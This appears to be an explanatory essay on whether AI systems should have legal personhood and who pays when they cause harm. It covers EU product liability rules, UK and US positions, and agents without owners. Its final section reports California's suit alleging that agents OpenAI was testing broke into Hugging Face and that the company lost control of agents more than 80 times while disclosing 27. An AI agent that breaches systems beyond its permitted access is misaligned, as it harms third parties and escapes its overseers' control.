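Suppose a software agent manages the heating of a warehouse and buys its electricity, which brings the owner €15,000 a year before the cost of accidents. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that an error by the agent starts a fire that destroys €1 million of a neighbour's property. The expected damage is therefore €20,000 a year, more than the agent is worth to its owner.

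If the owner is fully liable and able to pay, he will make the agent safer or switch it off. Suppose instead that the agent is a legal person with €10,000 of its own and insurance for €90,000, and the owner has no liability beyond that. If the premium equals the expected claims, accidents cost the owner and the agent together €2,000 a year. The owner is still €13,000 ahead each year, so he keeps the agent running. The neighbour bears an expected uncompensated loss of €18,000 a year and, if the fire happens, recovers €100,000 out of €1 million.

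An owner can do something similar today by putting the agent in a company with few assets, as Koops and his co-authors themselves suggested. The objection therefore can't be that electronic persons would introduce limited liability, but electronic persons could make it cheaper and divide the assets into smaller pools. Suppose the owner has ten such agents. If one company held them all, the neighbour could claim against their combined savings of €100,000 as well as the €90,000 policy. If each agent is a separate person, he can reach only the savings of the one that caused the fire.

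The remedy is to require insurance for the whole €1 million. Accidents would then cost the owner's side about €20,000 a year, and the owner would again have to make the agent safer or give it up. On a strict reading of the condition in the 2010 conclusion, the underinsured agent would never have qualified as a person. The shield objection therefore defeats limited personhood without adequate insurance, a possibility the article leaves open, but it does not defeat limited personhood that depends on full cover. However, full cover protects the neighbour just as well if the agent is the owner's property.

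Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called the idea a "slimy way" for them to avoid it. Delcker reported that some manufacturers supported the change, so the suspicion about their motives had some basis. But the 2010 article does not propose repealing product liability. A legislature could make the agent liable and still let the victim or the insurer claim against the producer of a defective program. The objection is sound as a warning about how someone might draft such a law.

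### Would another form of liability avoid the problem?

Ugo Pagallo, a legal theorist at the University of Turin, thought that Bryson and her co-authors had confused two kinds of status. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) separates legal personhood, the status of a full person with rights of its own, from legal agenthood, the capacity to act and be accountable in business. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, but they could be accountable in business to some degree. A master could grant a slave money or property, called the *peculium*, and Pagallo suggests a modern version for machines, along with registers and insurance. He would drop the idea of full personhood for machines for the foreseeable future.

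Pagallo is right that an argument against constitutional rights for robots isn't an argument against letting them trade. But his criticism is not quite fair to Bryson and her co-authors, who had said that legal personality can be divided. His legal agenthood is also very close to what the 2010 article calls limited personhood, and it has the same weakness, because a *peculium* can run out of money too. Pagallo treats how to keep such agents accountable as a practical question to be settled by experiment, and points to Japan's special zones for testing robots, including one set up at Tsukuba in 2011. That is sensible, but the tests would have to include, or at least simulate, some large losses to show whether the funds were adequate.

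Waltermann answers the shield objection more directly. She argues that the law constructs responsibility and can make both the machine and a human or company responsible, so making the machine liable need not let anyone hide behind it. Koops and his co-authors had already described one way to divide responsibility, with the agent liable in private law and a human or company liable in criminal law.

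If lawmakers adopt her solution for damages as well, the owner loses the protection that was supposed to encourage him to use unpredictable agents. In the warehouse example, the neighbour would claim €100,000 from the agent and its insurer and the remaining €900,000 from the owner. The agent's liability would then add only a convenient place to claim first, which matters mainly when the owner is missing or insolvent. Compulsory insurance with a direct claim against the insurer would provide that too.

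Others have defended personhood precisely on grounds of convenience. In October 2020 Parliament opposed legal personality for AI, and *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* argues that this was a mistake. An AI product may involve developers, deployers and users in several countries, linked by contracts that an ordinary claimant cannot make sense of without expensive help. A "digital person" would give the claimant one identifiable defendant close at hand.

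This is the best argument for machine personhood from the victim's side, and it builds on the problem Koops and his co-authors had described of enforcing claims against principals who cannot be traced. But a single defendant helps the victim only if it can pay, and the law could instead name one company in the chain as the defendant. The article also concedes that some people might use legal personality to deflect liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that lawmakers should perhaps rule it out in those cases. If they rule it out for self-driving cars, it is hard to see why they should not rule it out for other machines that can injure strangers.

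The shield objection is strong against limited personhood for accidents but considerably weaker for contracts, where Koops and his co-authors had thought the idea most useful. A shop that deals with a registered agent can look up the agent's liability limit and insurance, and can refuse the order, ask for payment in advance or charge more. If it goes ahead, it has accepted the risk, much as it does when it sells on credit to a small company. The warehouse owner's neighbour had no such choice. Even for contracts, as in the camera example, an insured agent or a company set up to own it would achieve much the same result as personhood.

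## Is there a liability gap for AI, and how has the law responded?

Neither Parliament in 2017 nor the signatories of the 2018 letter worked through a case to show whether existing liability rules were adequate.

Suppose a supermarket delivers groceries with a robot that learns faster routes from its own trips. The robot starts cutting a blind corner and knocks down a freelance translator, who breaks her hip. Her medical bills and lost income come to €60,000. The fall also destroys her phone, worth €800, and a laptop worth €2,000 that she uses only for work. A company outside the EU made the robot, and a Dutch company imported it.

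### Where the translator's claim can fail

Under ordinary fault liability, the translator has to show that someone was careless and that this caused her injury. If the supermarket followed the manual and the manufacturer tested the robot as thoroughly as anyone could expect, nobody was careless. She then gets nothing because of a gap in the rules, however good her evidence is.

If the manufacturer had ignored reports of near misses at corners, it would owe her compensation. But this would be difficult to prove, because the reports are on the manufacturer's servers and she would need an expert to connect them with a route the robot learned later. She may also be unable to identify the defendant, for instance if three shops in her street use the same model and she did not see whose robot hit her. And if the manufacturer ignores a foreign court's judgment, she will have trouble enforcing it.

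A simple test is to imagine that the court knows every fact and that every defendant is present and able to pay. If the victim would still lose, only a change in the rules can help her. Otherwise she needs better access to evidence, a register or compulsory insurance.

The law generally accepts that a pedestrian hit by a careful cyclist may get no compensation, so an uncompensated loss isn't always a liability gap. The translator has a better argument that there is a gap, because in most European countries the supermarket would have had to pay if a human courier had carelessly run her down. A robot can't be careless in the legal sense, so by replacing the courier the supermarket has removed a source of compensation.

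Under the 1985 directive, a producer had to pay for damage caused by a product that was less safe than people were entitled to expect, even if the producer had not been careless. The victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fits fairly well where a robot left the factory without the defect and later learned to cut corners on the street. The producer could also use the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Bertolini had pointed out in 2014. Either defence could defeat the translator's claim even if she had all the evidence, so Parliament's complaint about the rules was partly justified.

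### The EU's choices after 2017

The European Commission never proposed electronic persons. It left them out of its strategy of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and promised guidance on the 1985 directive instead.

In November 2019, the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reported that it saw no need to give machines legal personality, because people or existing organisations could be held responsible for the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause. Where the law did not yet hold them responsible, the group preferred to give them new duties rather than create a new kind of legal person. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a second advisory group, on trustworthy AI, also advised against legal personality in 2019.

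The liability experts recommended strict liability for whoever controls a technology that operates in public places and can typically cause serious harm. They also thought that a business using a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. A court would compare the robot with a human courier or, once machines outperform couriers, with similar machines. Either rule could give the translator a claim against the supermarket.

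In October 2020, Parliament adopted three resolutions, on the ethics of AI, civil liability and intellectual property, and opposed legal personality for AI. In the civil liability resolution, members asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. If the delivery robot were listed as high-risk, the supermarket's insurer would pay the translator's whole €62,800 without inquiry into fault or defects. Operators of other systems could avoid liability by proving they were not at fault.

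The Commission chose a weaker remedy in its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which left national fault rules in place and tried to make them easier to use. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, and that the breach had probably influenced what the system did, the court could presume that the breach had caused it.

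This would have helped the translator if the manufacturer had hidden reports of near misses, but not if nobody had been careless, because she would still have had to prove fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims lost some help with proof, but the gap in the rules did not widen.

The proposal may still be revived. In October 2026, Jahangir discussed renewed calls for AI liability law with the Italian member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, after incidents in which AI agents caused harm, some during testing. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back. A Green member said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". Product liability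 already covers chargers, and the EU has now extended it to software.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for governments to write it into national law. A robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules even if the accident happens years later. It may fall under the new rules if an update or its own learning has changed it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

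Software is now a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

The most important change for the translator concerns what the robot learned after its sale. A court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. Lawmakers add in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The manufacturer can no longer defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later if the defect lies in software within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Matthias's idea of control was much more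 demanding, because it required knowing what the machine might do.

The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such accidents, or obviously malfunctioned. If proof is still excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the preamble is a claim that would require her to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

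It also matters less which shop's robot hit her, because her claim is against the manufacturer. As the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its authorised representative or the Dutch importer. If neither existed, she could sue the firm that warehoused and dispatched the robot. If she can't identify any of these businesses, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking. No contract or national law may cap her compensation.

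She could still lose. An accident doesn't prove a defect, and a court might find the robot safe enough if it takes corners as safely as a careful courier. The supermarket is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot. The manufacturer can also still argue that the defect was undiscoverable, but it must now show this for the whole period in which it controlled the product, and member states may exclude the defence for some products.

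It is unclear how that defence fits with the preamble's statement on unexpected behaviour. Perhaps nobody could have discovered the robot's habit of cutting this particular corner, but a competent engineer could have discovered its capacity to pick up dangerous habits. The defence therefore depends on which of the two counts as the defect. Treating the capacity as the defect fits the preamble better, but no court has yet had to decide.

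If she wins, she recovers €60,800. This does not include the laptop, because the directive excludes property used only for work. It compensates only human beings, for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Invasions of privacy, discrimination and pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property) do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive, though national law may still provide a remedy.

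The exclusion of economic loss matters a great deal for software agents. When an agent buys a camera above its owner's price limit, the owner loses only money, so the directive does not apply. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

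### Britain and the United States

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* in July 2025. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the paper raises legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option. The reasons it lists in favour include filling liability gaps and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. The paper makes no proposals for reform.

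Those two reasons conflict, because separating a developer from liability removes a defendant. *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports that the commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that rapid progress made it worth discussing now. The commission's pending project on product liability will also consider AI.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, has published a statement on AI harms under existing English law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the statement's premise is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be responsible, but people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use.

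In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features. These laws stop courts from treating a machine as the defendant, but they don't make anyone else liable, so they don't help a victim who already had nobody to sue.

### Do AI agents reopen the gap?

The delivery robot has a manufacturer and an owner, but some recent scholarship discusses software agents that may have neither in any useful sense. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt to them. It suggests personhood could be useful when such an agent supports itself and has no owner, or no identifiable owner. It cites as a precedent the legal personhood of ships, whose owners are also often far away.

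The ship is an imperfect precedent for AI agents. A court can detain a ship in port and sell it to pay the creditors, but an agent may own nothing, and a copy may be running elsewhere by the time the court acts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that suing agents in their own name would require them to have assets that a court could seize. It also describes a simpler option, registering every agent that makes contracts to an identified human or company accountable for everything the agent does. The translator could face the same shortfall as the warehouse owner's neighbour if the delivery robot were the only defendant, but she could claim her whole loss from the supermarket if it were registered as fully accountable for the robot.

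Copying also makes it hard to say who the legal person would be. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues against personhood for current systems partly because it is unclear which instance would hold the status when a company runs many copies of one model. It adds that a machine without assets probably could not pay damages. The paper accepts that a fictional person, like a corporation, would avoid the problem of copies, since the legal person and the program would be separate.

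*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes such a fictional person, a registered "A-corp". The paper distinguishes thin identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human principal, from thick identity, which identifies the agent itself. It argues that thin identity is insufficient because the law could also give agents incentives, which requires identifying the particular agent. It predicts that too few people will register voluntarily and therefore discusses legal mandates.

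This is a more ambitious case for personhood than the one based on compensation. Thin identity is enough for the translator's claim, and insurance can pay it, but insurance can't give the robot a reason to drive more carefully. An A-corp could do so only if agents respond to a loss of resources in a stable way, and *How to Count AIs* itself addresses the objection that an agent might behave well only until it had the chance to do otherwise.

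*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead keep ownerless agents out of the market. Every obligation would attach to a legal person, and nobody could register an agent whose ownership is unclear. An agent that had lost its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired or it went too long without checking in, and participating systems would then refuse to deal with it. Like Karnow's register, the scheme protects only those who use it. A stranger harmed elsewhere by an unregistered agent would still have nobody to claim from. The paper leaves open whether the law should make such an agent a person, but a compensation fund would help the stranger, while personhood would not unless the agent had money in its own name.

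*Operational Agency* treats the gap mainly as a problem of evidence. It calls personhood an "opaque" fiction and proposes a "permeable" one, which would trace liability to the people whose choices the system carries out. That would help in the case of the hidden near-miss reports. But if everyone had been careful, courts would find no culpable choice to trace, and the translator case would need some form of strict liability.

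*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Baeyaert, who opposes formal legal status for AI but would recognise it in limited ways in particular fields, with humans remaining ultimately liable. The summary is wrong that the EU withdrew an electronic personhood proposal, because the Commission never made one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the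 attack and misled the public about its safeguards.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the models' developer is easy to identify. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference, according to Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026).

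Foreseeability is the part of the case closest to the accountability gap debate. The state alleges both that the models behave unpredictably and that the attack was predictable. These claims are compatible if a developer can foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it weakens any argument that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

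The case is a limited test of whether victims can get compensation. OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so responsibility does not have to be traced through a long chain of companies, and the plaintiff is a state with the power to investigate. California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and Xinhua report that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Restitution might return some money, but Hugging Face is not claiming its own damages in this case.

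Hugging Face would get little help from the new EU directive in a similar case, because it is a company. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of personal data files but not leaks, and Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company would have to rely on contract or national rules such as negligence.

By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in the California case. The court has yet to decide whether the attack was legally foreseeable, whether OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and whether its statements about safety were deceptive.
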